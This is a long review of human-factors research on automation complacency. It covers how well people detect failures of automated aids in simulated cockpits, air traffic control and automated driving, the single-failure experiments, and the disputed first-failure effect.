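To tell whether people would be better off without the automation, researchers have to compare these detection rates with those of people who do the job by hand. The 1993 group made this comparison in a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. People detected over 75% of engine malfunctions when they did all three tasks by hand, but when an automated routine monitored the gauges, they detected only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed.

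The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because a person working by hand has to deal with every malfunction, while one backing up a good routine has to catch only the few it misses. Some of the drop from 75% to 32% could come from the low-prevalence effect rather than from a loss of interest in the gauges. An experimenter could test this by having people work by hand with only two malfunctions per block.

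The aircraft's safety depends on the share of malfunctions that neither the automated routine nor the person catches. The 1993 detection rates and the manual rate of 75% give a rough estimate of this share, if the automation's reliability levels were 87.5% and 56.25%. The table uses the combined detection rate of 33% for both constant-reliability conditions.

| Condition | Malfunctions the routine misses | Share of those the person misses | Malfunctions nobody catches |
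|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no routine | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12.5% | 67% | 8% |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Alternating, 72% reliable on average | 28% | 18% | 5% |

With the better constant routine, people who were supposedly complacent let through a third as many malfunctions as people working by hand. With the worse constant routine, people let through slightly more than those working by hand. The alternating routine was less reliable than the better constant one, but the person and the machine together missed fewer malfunctions. These results show how much a change in people's monitoring can affect the number of malfunctions missed, but they don't justify making software fail more often.

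They also imply a break-even point. If people miss 67% of a routine's failures and would miss 25% of all malfunctions by hand, the routine helps only if it is more than about 63% reliable. Wickens and Dixon reached a similar number in 2007 by combining the results of 22 studies of automated aids. They estimated that below a reliability of about 70%, people do worse with an aid than without one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75%, and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

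Neither figure is exact. The threshold must depend on how well people do unaided, since an aid that is 75% reliable would greatly help someone who is right half the time but be a nuisance to someone who is almost always right. It also depends on how much effort people are willing to make. People have benefited from an alarm that caught only 68.75% of events, but they had to work harder to make up for its misses and did relatively worse at a second task.

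The percentage can also be misleading when faults are rare. If a fault occurs in one case out of a hundred, a broken alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time, which puts it far above the 70% threshold even though it is useless. The threshold makes sense for experiments in which faults are common, but meeting it doesn't show that an alarm for a rare emergency works.

### Attempts to improve monitoring

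In early versions of the simulation, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks in the middle, so people may have missed failures just because the gauges were out of the way. Wickens's SEEV model would predict more looks at a central display. Singh and colleagues therefore moved the gauges to the centre in their 1997 study. People still monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant, but not when it alternated.

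Researchers have also superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, and that didn't remove the problem either. These results suggest that distance alone doesn't explain why people failed to notice the pointers. They are consistent with SEEV, in which low expectancy could outweigh a better position. People can also look straight at a pointer while thinking about the tracking task.

Practice with the automation doesn't seem to prevent complacency. In the experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, people trained with the automated routine for 30 or 60 minutes before the test, and constantly high reliability still produced complacency. An hour is short by professional standards, so professionals are a better test. Morrison includes a comparison of eight experienced pilots with twelve nonpilots. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when working by hand and about 55% of failures under automation.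 They did better than the nonpilots overall but showed the same pattern.

The pilots' fall from 70% to 55% was much smaller than the fall from 75% to 32% among nonpilots in the same report. Flying experience may have partly protected the pilots, perhaps because they had spare attention while tracking or took the gauges more seriously, but eight pilots are too few to show how much. The result does show that beginners aren't the only people affected.

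The most successful remedy was to return the task of monitoring the gauges to the person temporarily. This is a form of *adaptive task allocation*, in which a task moves between person and machine during the work. In one experiment in the Navy report, eighteen nonpilots flew three half-hour sessions. Halfway through the second session, one group had to monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only those whose detection had been poor had to do so, and a third group kept the automation throughout.

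In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) reported that two adaptive groups caught more automation failures after a spell of manual control. One group switched to manual on a fixed schedule and the other switched based on each person's own results, but this made little difference. For the first 40 minutes, these two groups and a third all caught about 35% of the failures. After the manual spell, the adaptive groups caught about 62%. The advantage faded with time, but in a longer experiment a second manual spell after about an hour kept detection above its starting level. Experienced pilots benefited too.

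Farrell and Lewandowsky's habit model reproduced this finding. Either a revived habit of responding or a fresh memory of how often the pointers go out of range could explain the gain. The experiments didn't include a group that only took a ten-minute break or heard a warning, so some of the gain could have come from the interruption.

This remedy also leads to more missed malfunctions during the manual block. Suppose the routine was 87.5% reliable, with sixteen malfunctions per block. People who catch 75% of malfunctions would miss four during the manual block, whereas a person and the routine together would miss about 1.3. Afterwards, if the person catches 62% of the routine's misses instead of 35%, the two together miss about half a malfunction fewer per block. The manual block makes up for its extra misses only if the full improvement lasts for five blocks, and the shorter experiment had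 only four blocks left. So a manual block makes most sense when an error during it would do little harm, or when the person is nearly as good at the task as the machine.

Frequently handing a task back and forth between person and computer can also hurt performance. In another experiment in the Navy report, people could switch on automatic tracking for two minutes at a time, or the computer switched it on for them. In the preliminary results, performance was worse in sessions with more switches, though the drop seemed smaller when the person decided when to switch.

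### Where people look and what they say they trust

If misplaced trust causes complacency, people who say they trust a machine more should look at it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues tested this in a 2023 NASA conference paper, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, by combining three eye-tracking experiments. They distinguished trust based on how well the automation performs, how it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at the automated gauges less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relation.

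This correlation gives some support to the idea that trust reduces checking, but checking less could also increase trust. A person who seldom looks at the gauges will seldom see the routine fail, and may therefore rate its performance highly. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing what they see, for example by telling them different things about the same routine.

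In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people did a tracking task and monitored gauges with the help of a signalling system that was 70% reliable. The experimenters described the system to some people as automation and to others as autonomy, meaning a system that acts without human input. The description made no difference to how trust and looking changed over the three sessions. In both groups, trust in the system's performance rose from session to session while people looked at the gauges less.

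The paper's explanation is that experience helps people match their trust to what the system can do. That may be right, but 70% reliability is close to the point at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops helping, so it isn't clear that people should trust the system more and watch it less. People may also have looked less because they were tired, or because practice had taught them to read the gauges with fewer glances. The experiment tested only one level of reliability, so it can't separate these explanations.

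These eye-tracking results are more consistent than the detection results. People's trust in the automation's performance is correlated with how much they look at it overall, but in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, trust didn't lead them to look at the displays that most needed watching. An average of where people looked can't show why a particular person missed a particular failure. For that, a researcher needs to know whether that person was looking at the right gauge when it went wrong.

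Asking people how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for observing them. In the NASA analysis, only one of three kinds of stated trust was related to looking, and people can look at something without noticing what it shows.

### What a machine that fails one time in eight can show

The "high reliability" routine in the classic experiments missed one malfunction in eight. Over two hours, a person using it would encounter twenty or more of its failures and notice about seven, so nobody could have believed that it was nearly always right. The experiments therefore tested how people supervise a machine they know to be faulty, in a simulated cockpit where the engines malfunctioned about every 40 seconds.

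The experiments do show that people with other work to do can overlook failures they would otherwise easily notice, and that this can happen within 20 minutes, even if the machine has no long faultless record. This makes it more plausible that people would overlook the failures of a much more reliable machine, because whatever discouraged them from looking at the gauges should be stronger when there are even fewer failures to find.

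The experiments tested machines that were between 56% and 95% reliable, so they can't show how much worse people would be at catching the failures of a more reliable one. With a 99% reliable machine, people might still catch a third of the failures, or they might catch none. The difference is modest for the machine's owner but matters a great deal for a theory of complacency. It's also uncertain how well the results apply to pilots with passengers on board, who have far more reason to check than students in a laboratory but far fewer malfunctions to keep them alert.

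We also learn little from alternating reliability about how people respond to a good machine that gets worse. Tan et al. discuss automation that degrades silently, so operators have to infer the change from occasional errors while they work. People in the alternating groups saw the routine get better and worse from the start. Someone who has used a machine for a year before it deteriorates has had no such warning, and could easily behave more like the people in the constant groups.

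Averaging detection rates over many failures also hides any first-failure effect. A person who missed the first two failures and caught the third would have the same detection rate as one who caught the first and missed the next two.

Repeating the experiments with a more reliable routine quickly becomes impractical. With sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes, a 99% reliable routine fails about once an hour, and a 99.9% reliable one about once in ten hours. Very few volunteers will sit at a simulator long enough to encounter several failures, so researchers who want to study a reliable machine have mostly settled for having it fail just once.

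## Experiments in which the automation fails only once

Researchers study how people supervise a machine that seems perfect by letting the automation work correctly for nearly a whole session and then making it fail once. They want to know whether people who have had no reason to doubt the machine will notice the failure.

The method came from research on vigilance. Loeb and Binford (1970) had people listen for a signal that occurred only once per session, about 25 years before the best-known study in which automation failed only once.

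### One answer per person

The method needs many participants because each session gives the researcher only one yes-or-no answer. In the 1993 experiments, a person using the high-reliability routine gave twenty or more answers in two hours. If making a machine more reliable lowers the detection rate from 50% to 30%, a researcher who tests one failure per person needs about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the experiments described here had far fewer.

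Researchers can't easily use the same people again, because someone who has noticed one failure may expect another. When Volvo Cars tested its employees on automated driving, the researchers told them the study was about the experience of being driven. They revealed the real purpose afterwards and asked the drivers not to tell their colleagues, so that the next drivers could still be surprised.

When each participant faces only one failure, the researcher also can't tell whether some people are better at noticing failures than others. If half the participants notice it, everyone may have an even chance of noticing, or half may always notice and the others never. In the first case, someone who missed one failure has an even chance of catching the next. In the second, she will miss that one too, and her employer would do better to choose the people who monitor the machine more carefully than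 to retrain everyone.

### Thirty-six students, one failure at a time

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes the best-known test of this kind, with 36 students in three groups. One group did tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together, with the engine monitoring automated. Another group monitored only the engines, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task. Each student completed two half-hour sessions. The researchers compared how often students caught the single failure with how often they caught malfunctions while working by hand.

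| Task | Detection by hand | Detection of the single failure |
|---|---|---|
| All three flight tasks | 83% | 58% |
| Engine monitoring alone | 100% | 88% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% |

As in the 1993 experiments, people missed more failures when they had two other tasks to do. So people don't need to see a machine fail repeatedly before they start missing its failures.

The 58% detection rate comes from 14 detections in 24 sessions, so it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true detection rates that fit the data, is 39% to 76%. The 24 sessions came from only twelve students, so if some students were generally better at detecting the failure than others, the interval should be wider. In the extreme case, where each student would always do the same thing in both sessions, there are effectively twelve observations and the interval is 32% to 81%.

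People caught the single failure at a higher rate than the 33% detection rate under constant reliability in the 1993 experiment. This fits poorly with the idea that monitoring keeps getting worse as failures become rarer. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, and with so few students the true rates could be similar. But the result does not suggest that people stop noticing failures altogether when a machine fails once in half an hour rather than often.

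A more serious flaw in the comparison with manual work is that the manual figures come from a five-minute practice block, while the automated sessions lasted half an hour. The students could have caught less because of the automation or because they had been watching for longer. The simple visual task gives reason to take the second explanation seriously. It was an ordinary vigilance task, with much less going on than in a simulated cockpit, yet detection fell by 41 percentage points, compared with 25 for the three flight tasks.

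A fairer comparison would use only the early failures. Molloy and Parasuraman found that more students noticed a failure in the first ten minutes of a session than in the last ten, both with the three flight tasks and with the simple visual task. If early and late failures were equally common, students with three tasks must have caught more than 58% of the early ones, so the gap between automated and manual monitoring is smaller than 25 points when people have been watching for a similar time.

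In such small groups, only a very large difference in detection rates between early and late failures can be statistically significant. If 14 detections are divided between 12 early and 12 late failures, the split has to be at least 10 to 4 to be significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Significant differences in small studies therefore tend to be overestimates. Half of the sessions were second sessions, and some students had already noticed one failure by then, so not every result can be treated as a response to a first failure.

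### Automation or time on watch

Norman Mackworth made the first systematic laboratory measurements of the vigilance decrement, at the request of the Royal Air Force. His observers watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth could track the decline because each session had many signals. When a session has only one, a researcher has to compare sessions where it comes early with sessions where it comes late.

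By that test, Molloy and Parasuraman found a vigilance decrement in two of their three groups. The third group, which only monitored the engines, noticed early and late failures equally often. This doesn't fit the view that watching for something rare always wears people out within half an hour. Several moving gauges may have held the students' attention better than the simple visual task did, while those with three tasks gradually gave the gauges less attention. Or the failure may have been so easy to notice, for someone with nothing else to do, that detection had little room to decline.

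Monitoring automation for a long time might impair people by boring them or by overloading them. An experiment at Texas Tech University compared these two explanations in a driving simulator. Sixty people sat in a partially automated car for 40 minutes and pressed a button whenever they passed a car that had stopped too close to the road, a hazard the automation could not detect. Parked cars appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four seconds for others. The cars alternated between the left and right sides for some drivers and appeared on either side at random for others.

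Detection fell after the first ten minutes. Drivers did worse when cars came faster and when they couldn't predict the side, the opposite of what we would expect if boredom caused the decline. But each car was visible for only a third of a second, and eight or sixteen dangerous ones appeared every ten minutes, which made the task more demanding than an hour on an empty motorway. The experiment shows that overload can produce a decline, but not that overload makes people miss a failure after hours in which nothing happened.

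The drivers also pressed the button less often for cars that were parked safely. Dangerous cars made up 10% of the cars in the practice drive but only about 5% in the main one, so the drivers may partly have been learning to expect fewer of them. This low-prevalence effect would look much like a vigilance decrement in the first ten minutes.

### More experience and more reliable machines

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants performed a manual flying task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for a single automation failure over three sessions. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system. Time on watch would not fully explain this decline, because a good rest between sessions should restore monitoring. Participants also monitored less well when the system was more reliable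 and when the displays took more mental effort to monitor.

Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports two studies of the same design and adds that the decline with experience occurred for highly reliable systems. This is hard to explain by fatigue, which should also have affected people with less reliable systems. It fits the idea that people learn from a record without failures. It also fits Farrell and Lewandowsky's habit model, since each uneventful session is more practice at doing nothing.

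People's trust rose with the system's reliability, and as trust rose, monitoring got worse. Bailey also found that those who reported more trust, more confidence in automation and more frequent use of it monitored less well. So attitudes predicted behaviour here, unlike in Prinzel's experiment with the complacency questionnaire, where the high scorers seemed to be generally inattentive. But as with the NASA eye-tracking results, the relationship could arise partly because monitoring affected trust.

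*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), a US Navy laboratory study, gives the clearest evidence that people miss the rare errors of reliable machines. In the study, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made just two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of people correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the errors and rose among those who didn't, presumably because the machine had seemed flawless to them.

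With 73 people, the confidence interval for the miss is 24% to 46%, much narrower than in the 1996 experiment. People overlooked the miss twice as often as the false alarm, which confirms that a silent failure is harder to notice. The same laboratory had found a similar ratio, two and a half, with much less reliable automation. A designer told that people catch "half" of all failures should therefore ask which kind of failure the figure refers to.

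Foroughi and colleagues also tracked people's eyes. Those who noticed the errors looked at the central feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of looking in the two minutes around it. But half of those two minutes came after the error, so noticing it may have caused some of that complexity. They recommend designing for the individual operator and monitoring her state in real time. That may be sensible, but each person saw only one miss and one false alarm, which is too few to show that some people are reliably better at noticing errors than others.

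### Telling people when to expect a failure

The experiments so far confound what people believe about a machine with what they have seen it do. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) varied only what people believed. Participants did simulated air traffic control, where the main danger is a *conflict*, two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Automation found and resolved the conflicts but missed one. The instructions told some people to expect constant reliability and others to expect it to vary. The failure came when they expected either high or low reliability.

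People were better at detecting the failure when the instructions led them to expect low reliability. The automation's actual record was the same, so the difference must have come from the instructions. This supports the prediction that numbers or warnings can make people check more. Habit is a weaker explanation, because reading instructions gives people no practice at responding to conflicts. Trust also rose with time before the failure, so experience still mattered.

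The study also bears on Moray's argument that operators may be right to neglect a reliable machine because they have better uses for their attention. Automation lowered people's workload, but they did no better at the tasks that remained manual, and they reported feeling less engaged. If they had been shifting their attention to the manual tasks, their performance on those tasks should have improved. They may simply have wanted to make less effort, which benefits the operator, but passengers would not accept missed conflicts in exchange.

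In another air traffic control simulation, with 192 participants, how often people missed a failure depended greatly on which part of the automation failed. Some people had an aid that highlighted aircraft in conflict and left them to find a solution. Others had an aid that resolved conflicts by itself, and some had both. People with only the highlighting aid missed its single failure 42 percentage points more often than people with only the resolving aid missed that aid's failure.

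People with both aids did better than those with only automatic resolution, as long as the highlighting kept working. They noticed the failure of the resolving aid 23.6 seconds sooner, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when both aids failed on the same conflict, their miss rate was 15 points higher, probably because they used the highlighting to decide where to look and paid little attention to aircraft that weren't highlighted. A backup that draws attention to problems is therefore valuable only if it tends to fail at different times from the system it backs up, which wouldn't be the case if both read the same faulty sensor.

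Most of this evidence comes from people who don't supervise such systems for a living. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, however, tested experienced controllers qualified at the full performance level, using an aid that warned of conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than controllers working manually. Those who failed to detect it had looked less at the radar display, their source of raw information, so this looks like complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense.

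The experiment didn't compare the controllers with novices, so experience may still help. The eye-tracking result compares people who detected the conflict with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether looking more would have helped the second group detect it. Some drivers who met a single failure were looking straight at the danger.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

A failure in a driving experiment can be more vivid than one shown by a pointer on a screen. In one experiment, twenty people used a simulated automated highway, where cars travel in close groups and computers control their speed. They drove one second or a quarter of a second behind the car ahead, or led the group. In a staged emergency, the automation failed, and a driver who did nothing would have ended up a tenth of a metre from the car in front.

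Only half of the twenty drivers took over. The confidence interval is 30% to 70%, so the result is about as uncertain as that of the 1996 experiment. The drivers later rated the emergency as riskier than any other condition, which suggests that at least some recognised the danger but didn't act on it. They had also been less physiologically aroused and made less mental effort during automated driving. That would fit Bainbridge's description of a bored supervisor better than the overloaded participants in the three-task experiments.

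Volvo Cars carried out a larger series of experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 of its employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a test car that followed a robot-controlled car almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

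In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. The drivers got no reminders to watch the road, and the car braked by itself for an obstacle. Only one driver steered before the car braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. These results fit the usual description of complacency, although the instructions encouraged a good deal of trust.

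The next two experiments tested ways to prevent this. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long, and it no longer braked for the obstacle. Of the 76 drivers, 60 had also taken half an hour of training, with videos, that taught them the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

The reminders got people to watch the road far more than in the first experiment, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle. The training made no clear difference, as 16 of the 60 trained drivers crashed and so did 5 of the other 16. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference either, with 9 of those 30 drivers crashing, compared with 7 of the 30 who could take their hands off it.

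Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, six (38%) glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, so the researchers' summary that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle is slightly too strong. Only 7% of the drivers who avoided the obstacle glanced away in that time, so looking away was still associated with crashing. But the other ten who crashed, and all five who crashed in the earlier experiment, apparently watched the road for the whole five seconds and still hit an obstacle in plain view.

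Most of those who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and several had thought the car would deal with it. They rated their trust in the car at about 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been trying to explain to themselves why they hadn't acted. Others may never have believed they were in danger. The obstacles were soft, a safety driver was in the car, and some drivers pointed out that this was a controlled test. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

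If the results hold outside a test track, they weaken the link between checking less and missing failures. These drivers were looking at the raw information, and they don't seem to have overlooked the obstacle the way people overlook rare targets in a visual search. They saw it and expected the car to brake. Waiting to see whether it would was reasonable, but with three seconds left, it used up the time they had to steer.

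Instructions helped in Bowden's air traffic experiment but not noticeably here, possibly because of their timing. The air traffic instructions told people when the automation was more likely to fail. The drivers' training described the car's limits in general, up to two weeks before the drive, and the drivers then had half an hour of smooth driving before the obstacle appeared. A driver could remember that the car was imperfect and still not realize that it couldn't detect the rubbish bag.

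### How close these experiments come to a machine that fails once a year

The table compares the main experiments. For those that report a rate, the 95% interval treats every session as independent.

| Experiment | People | Failure | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molloy and Parasuraman, three tasks | Students | Engine automation fails | 58% noticed (39–76%) |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, monitoring alone | Students | Engine automation fails | 88% noticed (69–96%) |
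| Foroughi and colleagues | 73 participants | One missed target | 34% noticed (24–46%) |
| Foroughi and colleagues | The same 73 | One false alarm | 67% noticed (56–77%) |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Simulator participants | A failure on an aircraft display | Worse with more reliability and experience |
| Bowden and colleagues | Simulator participants | One missed conflict | Better when they expected low reliability |
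| Metzger and Parasuraman | Experienced controllers | One missed conflict | Worse than by hand |
| Automated highway | 20 simulator drivers | Speed control fails | 50% took over (30–70%) |
| Volvo test track | 76 drivers | Car ignores an obstacle | 72% avoided it (61–81%) |

Each percentage depends on how visible the failure was, how long people had to respond and what else they were doing, so the percentages can't be used to rank the automation from worse to better. The drivers had only one task and an obstacle straight ahead of them, which may help explain why their figure was 72%, compared with 34% for the missed target. The table shows that a substantial minority of people, and sometimes most, didn't deal with the one failure, even though they knew they were being studied and had been in the experiment for less than an hour.

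Automation that fails once per session in these experiments still fails much more often than many machines at work. Someone who supervises a machine for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, does so for 1,760 hours, or 2,640 sessions of 40 minutes. If the machine fails once a year, only one of those sessions includes a failure.

Half an hour is also too short for people to learn from experience that a machine is highly reliable. If engine malfunctions came as often as in the 1993 experiments, a student in the 1996 study would have seen the automation handle at most 47 of them before it failed. Someone who began with no idea of its reliability should then still expect it to fail about 2% of the time. The students who missed the failure may have trusted the automation from the start, because of the instructions or a lifetime of using machines that mostly work. The experiments may therefore be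 better evidence about the trust that people start with than about the trust that builds up over years.

It isn't obvious whether people would monitor better or worse after years of use. Volunteers are fresh, know that someone is watching them and may suspect that something is about to happen, which should make them more alert than an operator on an ordinary workday. But they also have less reason to care than a pilot or a controller. Bailey found that monitoring kept declining over three sessions, which suggests that longer use makes it worse, but three sessions are too few to show where the decline stops.

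If a machine failed once a year and its supervisors caught 34% of the failures, as in the near-perfect search task, they would miss about two failures every three years, only one fewer than if they caught none. At that rate, catching one failure would take nearly 5,200 hours of supervision, which is worth paying for only if the failure would be very costly.

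## Whether the first failure is missed more often than later ones

In the single-failure experiments, between one person in eight and two in three missed the failure, but they might have missed a second one just as often. To find out, researchers must either expose the same people to at least two comparable failures or compare two groups that differ only in whether they have met a failure before. Failures are comparable if they are of the same kind, are equally easy to see, and leave people the same amount of time to respond.

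The first-failure effect is easier to isolate with two groups, because both can meet the test failure at the same point in the session. When the same people meet two failures, the second always comes later, when they may be more tired or better at the task. Researchers can partly correct for this by having another group do the same task by hand.

People who missed the first failure also have to stay in the comparison. Suppose half of all operators always notice failures and the other half never do. If an employer dismissed everyone who missed the first failure, the detection rate would rise from 50% at the first failure to 100% at the second, even though no operator had become better at noticing failures.

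Researchers have cited Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 study as evidence for the first-failure effect. But only a comparison of the students' first and second sessions would test the effect, and the groups were too small for a strong test.

The term "first-failure effect" has a second meaning. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, uses it to mean that the first failure strongly anchors how a person later uses the system. Someone could notice every failure equally well and still show this effect, for example by refusing to use a machine again after its first mistake. The claim in this section is about how well people deal with the failure itself. That claim requires distinguishing the costs of an initial failure from the costs of later ones, as Wickens and Xu (2002) did in their literature review, *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*.

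### Cues that point to the wrong place

The name "first-failure effect" goes back to papers on target cueing that James Merlo, Christopher Wickens and Michelle Yeh wrote in 1999 and 2000. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) describes a task of this kind, in which a person looks for targets hidden in simulated terrain, identifies each one and gives its compass bearing. A symbol on a helmet-mounted or handheld display shows where to look, which saves a lot of searching. If the symbol is wrong, a person who follows it looks away from the target.

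Merlo and colleagues reported that people did worse the first time the cue was wrong than when it was wrong again later. Researchers also cite *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) as evidence for the effect. It reports two more target-cueing experiments on how the cue's accuracy and display clutter affected performance.

A first-failure effect should be relatively easy to find in target cueing. Someone who follows a wrong cue may look carefully at the place it indicates, find nothing there, and so learn that the cue can be wrong. An operator who overlooks a drifting gauge pointer gets no such evidence of a failure. The effect may therefore occur only for failures that people discover.

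Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the first-failure effect in a simulated command-and-control task. According to the summary in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), participants worked first without automation and then with automation of varying reliability. Some of the automation organised information, and some recommended decisions. Participants did poorly when the automation first failed, but could improve as they adjusted how much they relied on it.

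Failures of the more reliable automation also reduced people's accuracy more, especially when it had been recommending decisions. With less reliable automation, both kinds of support reduced accuracy when they failed. This fits the idea that people check a machine less when they trust it and more after it fails. But people also get better at a task with practice, so they could improve from one failure to the next without checking the machine more.

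Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), however, did not find a first-failure effect among pilots who used a display that predicted the paths of nearby aircraft. Wickens co-wrote studies with opposite results, so the disagreement can't be entirely due to rival laboratories using different methods. Parasuraman and Manzey called the evidence equivocal in their 2010 review.

### Two missed conflicts in two hours

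A US Federal Aviation Administration experiment shows how much the answer depends on what researchers compare. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had forty students watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Twenty students searched for these pairs without help. The other twenty had an aid that alerted them to the pairs but missed two, one early in the session and one near the end.

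| | First conflict the aid missed | Second conflict the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice, with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time to notice, by hand | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Students who never noticed, with the aid | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Students who never noticed, by hand | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The aided students took twice as long as those working by hand to notice the first conflict the automation missed, a statistically significant difference. At the second, the groups differed by only 2.1 seconds, which was not significant. The gap shrank by 12 seconds, mostly because the students working by hand became 9.8 seconds slower. The aided students hardly improved, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of a first-failure effect.

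The detection rates even point the other way. All twenty aided students noticed the first missed conflict within the 90 seconds it lasted, but five missed the second. The average detection times evidently leave out those five, because including five values of 90 seconds would have made the times vary far more than they did. Counting each miss as 90 seconds raises the aided students' average at the second failure to 42 seconds, much worse than the 28 at the first. With only twenty students, the difference in misses could still be due to chance (p = 0.06).

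By the plain definition, this experiment found no first-failure effect, since the aided students did no better at the second failure than at the first. The case for an effect rests on the comparison with the students who worked by hand, who got slower over the two hours. Something may have kept the aided students from slowing down too. Noticing the first failure might have kept them alert. Or the aid might have spared them two hours of tiring searches, although they reported at least as large an increase in tiredness as the others.

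The students also had little time to come to trust the aid before it failed. Six pairs appeared every half hour, and the aid missed one about midway through the first half hour, so it had caught at most five by then. The students knew from their instructions that it would probably miss a few. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students took their role as a backup seriously, and doubted that the results would apply to real systems that almost never fail.

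The 1993 gauge experiments are evidence against the strong version of the claim, that one failure is enough to make people watch a machine properly. The gap between constant and alternating reliability appeared only after about 20 minutes. By then, people using the high-reliability routine had probably encountered about four failures, but they still missed most of the later ones. They may not have noticed the early failures, in which case they had no reason to start watching more closely.

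### Newer tests

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, used a design that meets the basic requirement. Sixty people crossed a simulated street in front of an automated car, which usually switched on a band of white light to show that it was giving way. On the 37th of 50 crossings, the light came on but the car kept going at about 48 kilometres an hour. After twelve ordinary crossings, the same failure occurred on the 50th.

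At the first failure, 35% of people walked onto the road. People rated the failures as very risky, and their trust in the car fell. A car driving past at full speed is hard to overlook, so even those who walked out learned of their mistake, unlike people who overlook a gauge.

But all sixty people had met the first failure before the second, and no group met its first failure on the 50th crossing, so a change between the two failures could come from practice at judging the car's speed. The twelve crossings between the failures are also too few to show how people would behave after months without one.

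*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a 2020 simulator study of drivers' steering, warns that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practised at responding to them. Its experiment therefore varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. This makes responses less automatic, but it also makes a first failure harder to compare with a later one, because one may leave the driver more time than the other. Randomising the order solves this only if enough people take part.

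### When advice is wrong and when it is missing

Comparing failures of different kinds can also make a first-failure effect appear where there is none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of first failure in a simulated process-control task. A decision aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then, without warning, gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group worked without an aid.

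While the aid worked, it helped people diagnose problems faster, more accurately and with less effort. Wrong advice and missing advice both undid some of these benefits, but wrong advice harmed accuracy much more. People who received no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

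The difference makes sense, because people who get no advice at least know they have to find the answer themselves. The delay after missing advice might also have a simpler cause than complacency. The aided people had to resume a task they had recently left to the machine, while the control group had been diagnosing problems unaided all along.

Each person met only one failure, so the experiment can't show whether people do better the second time. But it does show how a comparison of first and second failures could mislead. If someone's first failure is wrong advice and her second is missing advice, her accuracy will probably improve even if she has learned nothing. The average across many people would also improve if wrong advice usually came first.

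### Beliefs, surprise and practice

If people do miss first failures more often, the reason could be that they overestimate the machine's reliability, never imagined that it could fail in that way, or are out of practice at doing its job. All three could operate at once, but they have different remedies, so it matters which is strongest.

According to the checking rule, people would miss later failures less often because discovering the first one raises their estimate of the error rate. Bowden's experiment supports this explanation, since people detected a failure more often when their instructions led them to expect lower reliability. But Wickens and Xu found only a weak relationship across studies between how reliable automation is and how much its failures harm performance. That relationship should have been stronger if people's beliefs about a machine followed its actual record and they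 adjusted their checking closely to those beliefs.

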